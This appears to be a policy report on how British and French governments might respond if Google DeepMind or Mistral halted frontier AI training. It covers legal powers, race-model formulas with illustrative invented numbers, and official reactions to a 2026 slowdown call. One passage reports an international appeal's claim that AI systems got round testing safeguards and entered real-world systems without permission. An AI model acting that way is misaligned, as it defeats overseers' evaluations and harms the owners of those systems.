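| About €5 billion | Scaleup Europe Fund | Public and private | Has invested an undisclosed part in Mistral |
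| €3 billion | Mistral's September 2026 round | Mostly private, some public | Raised |
| €129,849.19 | Finance ministry's part of the chatbot trial | Public | Spending limit for 2025 |

These sums overlap and should not be added together.

### Should Europe stop building frontier models?

In September 2025 the Commission said European AI was essential to the continent's future independence. A year later von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europeans did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. She wanted European companies to excel at using AI in factories, hospitals, farming and self-driving cars. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, called this a major shift.

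Some entrepreneurs agreed. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal AI company Legora, said that trying to build a competitive frontier laboratory in Europe now felt very unrealistic. He argued that governments and companies should work out how to profit from the technology rather than how to catch up.

In his essay "Build or surrender", published on 15 October 2026, Arthur Mensch answered that leaving frontier models to the United States and China would be "a fundamental mistake" and would lock Europe into economic dependence. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the reasoning. Europe let others build the internet's main services and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. The owner of a closed model decides its price, how customers may use it and which versions stay available. On 20 October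 Mensch said that a Europe that only built applications would get "leftovers" and a large trade deficit.

Jarek Kutylowski, the head of the German translation company DeepL, said that companies now spend on AI models some of what they used to spend on software engineers' salaries. If the models are American, that money leaves Europe.

Mensch has an interest in the outcome, since Mistral plans to raise more capital and increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. The trade argument is also weaker than it sounds, because European companies will keep buying American models if Mistral's are worse. The argument about control is stronger, because the American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were the kind of event Mensch warned about. Von der Leyen's plan works only while American companies are willing and allowed to sell. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface,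 took a middle position, arguing that Europe does not need to win the race to build the largest models but must maintain enough technical depth to keep using AI well.

Nobody in this argument proposed stopping for safety reasons, but the argument affects how a halt at Mistral would look. A Commission that already doubts whether Europe needs its own frontier models would find a halt easier to accept. French ministers, who have called Mistral a national champion, would probably see it more as Mensch does. Mensch would also have to explain the halt to critics, who could quote his own "Build or surrender" against him.

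### Investment screening

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, British ministers can review a deal that gives someone control of a company or an asset if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security. Control can mean crossing 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes, or gaining material influence over the company's policy. If ministers conclude that the risk is real, they can block the deal or attach necessary and proportionate conditions.

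If a company stopped training, nobody would acquire anything, so ministers would have no deal to review. They could not review Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind either, because the Act covers only deals completed since November 2020.

The Act could matter afterwards, because its definition of assets includes code, designs and trade secrets. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. If Alphabet responded to a halt in London by transferring research or model weights to another company, ministers might be able to intervene, even if both companies belonged to the same group. They would have to show that the transfer itself endangered national security. Blocking the transfer would keep the technology in Britain but would not force anyone to use it for training.

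A foreign investor needs the French economy minister's permission to take control of a company in a sensitive field, such as AI research. Investors from outside Europe also need permission to pass 25% of the votes in an unlisted one. Permission depends on whether the investment could harm public order, public security or national defence. Mistral's whole September round amounted to about 14% of the company, so Samsung cannot have passed 25% through that round alone.

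As well as vetoing a sale, the French minister may require a buyer to keep research, skills and production in France. If Mistral halted, its value fell and an American company offered to buy it, the minister could refuse the sale or approve it on condition that the buyer continued the research in Paris. This is the closest investment screening comes to compelling development, but the condition would bind only a buyer who accepted it, and the existing managers could avoid it by not selling.

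### Contracts, grants and computing time

A government can stop buying from a company that halts, but it would have to consider whether the halt gave it grounds to punish the company. British contracts usually let a department leave early by giving notice. To claim compensation, the department would need to show a breach, and stopping research is a breach only if the supplier had promised newer models. British courts can also overturn a minister's decision that is irrational or made for an improper purpose. The Google DeepMind agreement would not help the government, because it contains no enforceable promise and states that the agreement will neither favour nor disadvantage the company in future purchasing.

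French public bodies have a broader right. They can end an administrative contract for reasons of general interest if they compensate the supplier, and they can change some terms without its consent. They cannot change a contract so much that it becomes a different one, so a ministry that had ordered a chatbot could not use that contract to make the supplier train a frontier model.

Grants are easier to stop, because they normally fund specified work and the recipient may have to return the money if that work isn't done. Computing time on public machines is even easier to reassign. But Google trains Gemini in its own data centres and Mistral is building up its own capacity, so losing access to a public supercomputer would hardly worry either company.

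Moving French support to another developer is more realistic than using it as a threat. The Italian company Domyn leads a European consortium that is training a frontier model for use across the EU in all its official languages. France could back that project or, where the licence allowed, pay another team to build on Mistral's published weights without Mistral's agreement. A large French subsidy to a single company would probably need the Commission's approval under EU state aid rules, and that takes months.

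French defence buyers would find it harder to switch, though they are trying to make it easier. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the arms procurement agency is reviewing its contracts to force suppliers to use open architectures that can take AI from start-ups and from AMIAD. France has had less success in getting its neighbours to share its dependence on Mistral. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that Arcadia, a command system involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, failed to win European funding because it seemed too French.

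In June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest of the nation, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The phrase matches Article 346 of the EU's founding treaty, which lets a government set aside ordinary European rules, including those on open competition for contracts, where its essential security requires it. The declaration may make it easier for France to give work directly to Mistral or to a replacement, but it does not oblige Mistral to build anything.

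### Emergency powers

Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, through war or terrorism, national security. The regulations must be urgent, necessary and proportionate, and they expire after 30 days unless ministers renew them. They can allow ministers to requisition property, but cannot ban strikes. A company's decision to leave its models as they are seems unlikely to meet these conditions, because the public would still have the same AI as before.

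Parliament could instead pass a new law, as it did in April 2025 to force British Steel's Chinese owner to keep open the Scunthorpe blast furnaces it was preparing to close. MPs and peers passed the act in one day, Saturday 12 April. It let ministers order a steel company to keep its plant running, and take over the plant themselves if the company refused.

Gemini would be much harder to keep going than the steelworks, where the furnaces were in Lincolnshire and the workers wanted to keep them lit and already knew how to make steel. Alphabet's computers are in many countries, and only some of its staff are in London. An order to continue training would also require researchers to invent things they might believe to be dangerous, and they could resign or come to work and achieve very little.

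French ministers already have a power that might, on paper, cover a developer's halt. Since 2023 the government has been able to requisition people, companies, property and services by decree if there is a present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, to the population, to French territory or to the state's institutions. The measures must be proportionate and end when the need does. The state can also tell companies with defence contracts to fill military orders first.

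In peacetime, a halt at Mistral would not come close to meeting that test. A war might change that, and Vautrin's ministry justified its June declaration by the need to be ready for a major conflict by 2030. Even in wartime, the government could seize computers and existing models more easily than it could compel good research. Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, forbids forced labour, with an exception for emergencies that threaten the life or well-being of the community.

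In ordinary times, neither government has an existing power to make its developer resume training. Ministers would have to persuade the company, pay it or replace it.

### Competition law and an agreed slowdown

British and EU competition law treat a company that stops alone very differently from several companies that agree to slow down. Both ban companies from making agreements that restrict competition and from abusing a dominant position.

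A company that decides by itself to halt has made no agreement, so a regulator would have to show that it dominated a market and abused that position, for example by limiting technical development at consumers' expense. Mistral does not dominate any market, and although Google dominates internet search, Gemini has strong competitors whose products customers could buy the same day. Competition law also places no general duty on companies to invent, so a lone halt carries little legal risk.

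An agreed slowdown is legally riskier. Article 101 of the EU treaty and the British Competition Act 1998 both list agreements that limit "technical development" as examples of what they forbid. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI companies would be slowing a dangerous product rather than suppressing a safer one, as the carmakers did, but the case shows that an agreement about the pace of technology can break the law even if nobody fixes a price.

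Companies can defend an agreement by proving that it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions, and leaves real competition in place. If the leading developers agreed to pause training for three months while they finished a shared safety test, they could argue that a safer model is a better one and that they still compete on price and service. Indispensability would be harder to prove. A regulator could ask why each company had not paused on its own, and they could truthfully answer that none would dare while the others continued. They would also need to explain why the pause had to last three months rather than one.

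A chief executive who publicly offers a conditional pause takes a legal risk, because the offer may look like an invitation to rivals to collude. An unconditional halt is legally safer but more expensive, which may discourage developers from being careful.

Governments can reduce this risk. British ministers may exempt an agreement from the ban for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", as they did in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. The Commission can give companies informal guidance or formally declare that the ban does not apply. If a law required all developers to pause, they would not need an exemption, because they would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves. A host government would therefore have a legal way to start extending one company's halt to all developers, at least within its own territory.

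On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement six days earlier, when Dario Amodei published an essay proposing a slowdown and Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed. They argue that a slower pace makes a paid subscription worth less. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone.

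Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and asked the American government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask for an exemption but object to their acting without one.

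The companies would find it harder to defend themselves on safety grounds under American law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, and held that such arguments were for Congress to consider. Winning plaintiffs can also claim three times their losses. In Europe, companies can argue safety benefits to a regulator under the four conditions, and British ministers can grant an exemption. Britain also allows private claims, and a tribunal can let one person sue on behalf of millions of consumers, so Google's London staff could not treat the case as purely American.

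For these reasons, halting alone is legally the simplest option for Google DeepMind or Mistral, but it is also the option that most exposes the host government to foreign competitors.

### How far to trust the money

The size of an investment is a poor guide to how a government would react to a halt. If Mistral stopped, the €109 billion of investment Macron announced would barely be affected, while the company's far smaller September funding round would lose much of its purpose. Private pledges are also not government money, although ministers who have boasted about them will worry if investors start to leave.

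A halt in training might not reduce the demand for data centres. Running existing models accounts for a growing share of the cost of AI, as the Cabinet Office noted when it paid Doubleword to make running them cheaper. A country with plenty of computing capacity could earn money for years from models that nobody was improving. Britain's growth zones and the French campuses could therefore remain useful during a pause.

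Money can still influence ministers in ways that are hard to measure. Officials who have backed a company tend to defend it, and a public fund that has just bought shares at a record price would be embarrassed to explain a fall in their value. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute told Soares and Jahangir that the EU takes digital sovereignty more seriously than before but has not reduced its dependence. European leaders have put a lot of political effort into independence and gained little of it, so they might resent a halt more than the amount of money involved would indicate.

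Yet governments sometimes accept limits on things they have paid for. Britain helped to fund the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine and celebrated it as a national achievement. In April 2021, when regulators linked it to rare blood clots, ministers accepted advice to offer people under 30 a different vaccine. The data on the harm was public, and other vaccines were ready to use. If Google DeepMind stopped, British ministers could use American models instead, but the evidence of danger might exist only inside the company.

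## What models of technology races predict about a host government

Economists and philosophers have built formal models to work out when competitors in a dangerous race will hold back. The models help identify the beliefs that would lead a government to support or oppose a halt, though they cannot show what British or French ministers would do. In most of the models, whoever decides to slow down also controls the technology. A host government doesn't control it, so applying the models to one takes an extra step.

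### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

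A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the cut gains it ε × s × e/μ. But with n teams it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

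s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually increase the danger, which is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. But when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

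When every team's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by e, the enmity between the teams, which is just low enough to make overtaking too risky for the runner-up. Against a bitter rival (e = 1), a leader 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster, and one 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk.

The formulas suggest that a halt by one developer might achieve little. If one of five bitter rivals dropped out and nobody knew anyone's capability, the risk would fall only from 80% to 75%. If everyone knew that the team dropping out was in last place, the risk would not change. Mistral is much closer to last place than Google DeepMind is.

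### Races between states

Later researchers replaced the teams with countries. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two equal countries develop AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. Accelerating improves a country's chance of coming first but imposes a cost on both, through accidents, misuse or war. Let x be the chance that a country comes first if it keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates. The outcome depends on whether the shared cost is greater than

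(0.5 − x) × (prize for first place − prize for second place).

If the prizes are 10 and 4 and x is 0.2, this comes to 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. When the shared cost is below 1.8, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. When it is above 1.8, neither wants to accelerate if it trusts the other not to. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the real race as this second case, a problem of trust. But however large the shared cost is, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because it will suffer that cost anyway.

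Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked how bad losing control of AI would have to be for a state to pause out of self-interest. They assumed that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their formulas can be applied to a case where the winner takes all, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both sides behave alike. In that case, the leader should pause, even if its rival is racing, once a catastrophe would be about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The laggard should pause at about 3.6 times if the leader has paused, and at about 16 times if the leader is racing. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

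*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which followed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, also finds that restraint starts with the leader, in a model of two competing companies. Their race becomes dangerous once the more advanced company passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research improves. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, while the follower keeps racing until it draws level. At intermediate risk, either pattern can hold, depending on what each company expects of the other.

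The two company models reach different conclusions about information because they treat timing differently. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Teams in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy about internal AI models makes restraint harder, because firms can respond to each other over time but not to progress they can't see. Repeated choices are the more realistic assumption, since real developers train one AI model after another, and they give outside testers a useful role in revealing progress.

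Most of these models assume hostility between the racers. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security is its own capability minus its rival's, weighted by how much it fears that rival, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure. Britain and France fear Chinese capability more than American capability. If American companies stayed ahead during a European halt, the loss of security would be smaller than these models imply, though the American restrictions of June 2026 showed that there would still be some loss.

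### What a middle power can gain

Researchers call countries outside the two-way race between the United States and China "middle powers". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has influence through its market, its region or its rules. It treats France as a borderline case because the estimated computing power behind Mistral's models falls below the paper's frontier threshold. Britain fits the definition awkwardly because Google DeepMind is based there.

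A middle power could try to lead. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed. Countries that owned such models could bargain over limits on them. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that five American companies may invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

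A country can try to lead on limiting AI without owning the technology. This takes fewer resources, but Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that it no longer works, because Washington would defend its companies against any foreign rule that seriously hurt them, and a middle power would use up scarce influence for the benefit of the whole world. This objection applies strongly to a French campaign supporting a halt at Mistral, since other countries would receive most of the benefit.

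A middle power could instead follow one superpower, committing itself to that country's AI in return for access and security, an option Chatham House describes. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager", because the follower must hope that its patron wins, keeps control of the technology and continues to respect the follower's sovereignty. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, are more optimistic and think middle powers can lead in adopting frontier AI. A follower could tolerate a halt at home while its patron kept selling it AI, but it would have little reason to campaign for a halt abroad. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that warns partners in an American-led supply chain agreement against joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's.

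The third option is to broker limits between other countries. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities, trusted middle powers can mediate and certify. There is a precedent in military AI, where the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain hosted successive summits, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation*. Brokering takes few resources and suits Britain, which has a testing institute and a coming G20 presidency. Getting the main parties to accept a broker would be difficult. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that China cannot accept outside access to its model weights and that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty.

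### Loosening rules or exporting them

Governments also compete through their rules. In regulatory competition, one state loosens its rules to keep companies, its neighbours do the same, and all end up with weaker rules than they wanted. Opponents of the AI Act relied on the fear of losing companies. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) records a trade association's warning that the Act would reduce investment in European AI, and wider worries about a brain drain.

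The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the opposite, the Brussels effect. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) explains that companies often follow EU rules even where those rules have no legal force, because the European market is too valuable to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that these companies then lobby other governments to adopt the same rules, because the cost of compliance keeps out competitors.

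It is unclear how well this works for AI, and Schwab and colleagues give arguments on both sides. EU data protection law made companies rebuild their systems, and they had no reason to maintain a weaker version elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full paperwork. But the safety measures in the EU's code for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

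The EU's decisions fit the theory of regulatory competition better where European companies bear the cost of the rules. The postponed high-risk rules would have applied to many European manufacturers and employers, while the frontier rules, which kept their dates, fall mainly on American companies. Anthropic's plan to watermark text from future Claude models is a small example of the Brussels effect. Governments have been slower than companies to copy the EU. In July 2026, the EU was the only one of the twenty jurisdictions studied by Schwab and colleagues that legally required developers to evaluate their models. Britain is competing for something slightly different, since its ministers seem to worry more that developers will withhold their models than that they will leave.

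If a European developer halted, the EU could use the Brussels effect to extend the halt to others. It could refuse to admit more dangerous models to its market, and foreign developers would have to choose between selling to Europeans and developing models quickly. Under regulatory competition, where governments loosen their rules to attract companies, no government would dare to try this first.

### A rule for the decision

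A simple rule combines these considerations. A host government prefers to back a halt when

p × B > C.

- p is the added chance that rivals slow down because the host backs the halt. If they would slow down with probability 4% anyway and 9% with the host's support, p is 5%.
- B is the harm that the host's country avoids if they do.
- C is the growth and independence that the country loses because its government backed the halt.

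C is smaller than the full value of the lost AI progress. The developer has already stopped, so by backing the halt ministers give up only the chance of talking it into resuming. (Retaliation from Washington would add to C, but the example leaves it out.)

All the numbers in the table are invented. In this example, a disaster would cost either country £50 trillion and a slowdown would reduce the chance of one by two percentage points, so B is 0.02 × £50 trillion, or £1 trillion.

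| | Host of a frontier developer | Host of a trailing developer |
|---|---|---|
| p | 5% | 0.5% |
| B | £1,000 billion | £1,000 billion |
| **p × B** | **£50 billion** | **£5 billion** |
| Loss if the halt lasts | £100 billion | £40 billion |
| Chance that pressure would end it | 30% | 50% |
| **C** | **£30 billion** | **£20 billion** |
| Decision | Back the halt | Do not back it |

The two hosts' answers differ because of p. The trailing developer's host would back the halt if its p rose above 2%, and the frontier developer's host would stop backing it if its p fell below 3%. Halving the trailing host's C to £10 billion would not change its answer.

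A government gives up more by endorsing a halt when it has more influence over the developer. France has more influence over Mistral than Britain has over Google DeepMind, so French pressure against a halt is more likely to work, and French ministers would give up more by not applying it.

Britain may not belong in the frontier column. OpenAI and the Chinese laboratories would care a great deal if Google stopped training, but much less about whether Britain approved. If British approval added only one percentage point to p, p × B would be £10 billion and the government would do better to stay out. To raise p further, the government would have to do more than approve, for instance by getting rivals to negotiate or having the AI Security Institute confirm the danger.

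### Predictions

The rule and the models lead to three predictions, which the reactions to the slowdown call of September 2026 can partly test.

- The host of a trailing developer should resist a general slowdown, because it would preserve the leaders' advantage. It should object less to limits on the leaders alone, which would let its own developer catch up. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, suggests the contrary, that countries badly placed for an AI economy might try to slow progress down. French support for a slowdown that bound Mistral would count against the prediction.
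- A host with little control over its developer should seek a convening role. It cannot offer the developer's restraint as a bargaining chip, but it can offer a meeting place and expert testers. The prediction fails if such a government stays silent or simply repeats Washington's position.
- A visible incident should raise B, or more exactly ministers' estimate of it. If an accident convinced them that a slowdown would cut the risk by ten percentage points instead of two, p × B for the trailing host would rise to £25 billion, enough to change its decision. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to make cooperation possible, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety, but warn that the results depend on institutions that exist beforehand. If ministers' positions stayed the same after a serious incident, the prediction would be wrong.

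### Where the models are weak

Nobody has measured the payoffs. If a slowdown reduced the risk of disaster by 0.02 percentage points instead of two, B would be £10 billion and neither host in the example would back a halt, even if its support were certain to make rivals slow down. Informed people disagree by at least that factor of 100. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes vast differences in what people expect AI to do, and cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the race between the United States and China is so far more story than fact. Because the numbers are so uncertain, anyone can make the rule fit a government's decision afterwards, so the predictions about direction are more useful than any calculated result.

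Fear of a disaster may also restrain governments less than the rule implies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

The models also treat each state as a single actor, which leaves out disagreements among EU members and within governments. Brookings reports that France at first opposed joining the American-led supply chain agreement, which the EU joined in June 2026. It also reports that member states still compete over where to put computing centres and which country's company should lead. Within one government, the security minister and the industry minister could agree on p and B but disagree completely about C.

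The rule also has no term for domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party also plays a game for re-election, which can conflict with the country's long-term interest. A prime minister might back a halt that had no chance of influencing rivals because frightened voters wanted it, or oppose a worthwhile one because it would cost jobs in a marginal constituency. Votes may matter more to ministers than B, because they might never be able to prove that benefit.

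## How governments reacted when developers called for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the leading AI companies to slow down. Within days, European officials had to say what they thought of developers who warned that their own industry was moving too fast. Their answers, and what their governments did over the next three months, are the best available evidence of how those governments would react to a real halt.

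### What Amodei asked for

*Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026), published by Reuters, reported that Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly and agree on safety standards without waiting for legislators. Permanent evaluators would work inside each company and check that it kept to the standards. Amodei also asked for a waiver from American competition law so that the leading developers could work on safety measures together. He meant these steps to accompany regulation, because "passing laws can take time" and AI was advancing quickly.

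Amodei's essay called for a coordinated slowdown, so the companies broke no promise by continuing to release models. On 22 September, ten days after the essay, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two versions of GPT-6. As a result, no government had to deal with a company that had stopped.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Demis Hassabis said the essay's direction was correct. His support matters most to Britain, but he had given up daily control of Google DeepMind five weeks earlier, and his approval did not commit Alphabet to anything.

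On 23 September the heads of several AI companies asked the United Nations to regulate the technology they were building, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei said there that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Governments could agree to regulate much more easily than to slow down, because promising future rules did not require them to do anything that autumn.

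### The companies' objections

Most of the European companies that spoke up rejected the essay. Mistral said some incumbents were using the moment to "consolidate their market position" and pushing for regulation that would favour them. It added that the risks had already been clear for months. Mistral's Arthur Mensch said the company would not slow down, and a month later he published his case for building frontier models in Europe. Clément Delangue, who runs the software company Hugging Face, wanted to accelerate but liked the idea of placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Raphael Auphan of Proton, a Swiss privacy company, called the American proposals "totally self-serving".

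The accusation does not fit the essay well. Amodei addressed the leading developers, and if only they slowed down, Mistral would have a better chance of catching up. Mistral was more worried about the rules that might follow. Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German AI start-up, similarly warned that regulators would discourage open development near the frontier if they separated big laboratories from newcomers "on the basis of arbitrary thresholds".

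Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, objected that a handful of companies would decide what counted as dangerous, choose the inspectors and get an exemption from competition law, which he called regulatory capture. This would be a problem even if Amodei were completely sincere. A developer that halts alone largely avoids the objection, because it applies its judgement only to itself.

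### What French, German and Commission officials said

Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, responded much like Mistral. He told Reuters that those in the lead wanted to slow down everyone behind them so they could stay first, and that he could "clearly see their self-interest". Germany's digital affairs ministry said that stopping AI development was unrealistic because Europe needed digital sovereignty. Its statement came closest of all the official reactions to rejecting a pause outright, though Amodei had asked companies to slow down, not stop.

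Ursula von der Leyen, by contrast, said on 16 September that the EU's AI law put it in a position to shape global efforts to deal with the risks. She used the companies' warning to argue for rules the EU already had, and did not take a side on how fast development should go.

A halt by Mistral would reveal a difference between the French and German objections, which otherwise seem alike. Lescure could hardly accuse Mistral of protecting its lead, because the company has no lead and would fall further behind by stopping. The German argument would become stronger, since Europe would lose its best-known supplier of independent models. A French minister who wanted Mistral to resume would therefore probably talk about sovereignty and say little about the company's self-interest.

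Both reactions fit the prediction from models of technology races that a country hosting a trailing developer should resist a general slowdown. But they are weak evidence of policy, because Lescure was giving a reporter his opinion and the German ministry's position comes from one sentence in a news report. Germany's head of government also signed something more cautious three days after that report appeared.

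### The September statement

The document was a joint appeal that Norway and Finland launched for the UN General Assembly. Its signatories said that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission. They also noted that leading scientists and executives feared that development could outrun people's ability to manage the risks. The text, published on 21 September as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

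- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when models cross capability thresholds.

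The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down or stop. Their third request comes closest, because a threshold that triggers an international meeting could also trigger a pause, but they left open what the meeting would decide. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, went further in its response and called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*).

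The Finnish list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Another country may have joined by then, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission, but only eight of the EU's 27 member states were on the list, so the text did not have the backing of the whole EU. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

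Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, did sign. Germany therefore wanted compulsory testing of frontier models but thought it unrealistic to stop developing AI. These views are compatible until a model fails its test. Testing before release achieves little unless a bad result can delay or prevent the release, and the signatories did not say what should happen if a model failed.

Britain's reason for staying out is unclear. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported for the Press Association on 22 September that the government was under pressure to sign. Andy Burnham was about to offer Britain as a broker between the major powers, and a broker might avoid a text that neither Washington nor Beijing had accepted. Or Britain may have stayed out simply because the United States did. At all four AI summits, Britain had signed when the United States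 did and stayed out when it did not. Neither country signed the September appeal, and neither was on the first list of signatories to another declaration in Paris in November 2026. These six matching decisions do not prove that Britain follows Washington, but a prime minister who endorsed a halt against American wishes would break a consistent pattern.

### France's declaration in November

France, which had also not signed the September appeal, signed the Paris declaration on 9 November with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, all of which had backed the appeal. The text, published as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), also lists ten companies, including Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google. Germany was not among the first signatories, but the declaration remained open to new signatures.

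The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse in cyberattacks and "model misalignment, including loss of control". They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. They also promised to comply strictly, "across the model lifecycle", with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation.

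The joint statement that France produced as host of the Paris summit in February 2025 did not mention loss of control. Twenty-one months later, the French government named it as a risk and got Mistral, its national champion, to do the same. In September Mistral had accused American companies of exploiting safety for their own benefit, but it was willing to sign a safety text alongside two of them as long as governments were involved and nobody had to slow down.

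The declaration would help Mistral defend a halt. Its signatories said that the safety promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 had laid the groundwork for cooperation, so French ministers would find it awkward to dismiss a decision based on those promises. If Mistral found that a model could not meet a recognised safety standard, it could cite the declaration as its reason for stopping. A halt based on a general fear about the pace of progress would be harder to defend, because no standard covers that.

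### Narayan's claim that Britain had banned superintelligence

British politicians were already arguing about AI risk when Amodei's essay appeared. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. He stressed that present models posed little risk and that the worry was superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, emerging from systems that improve themselves. Questioned in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell.

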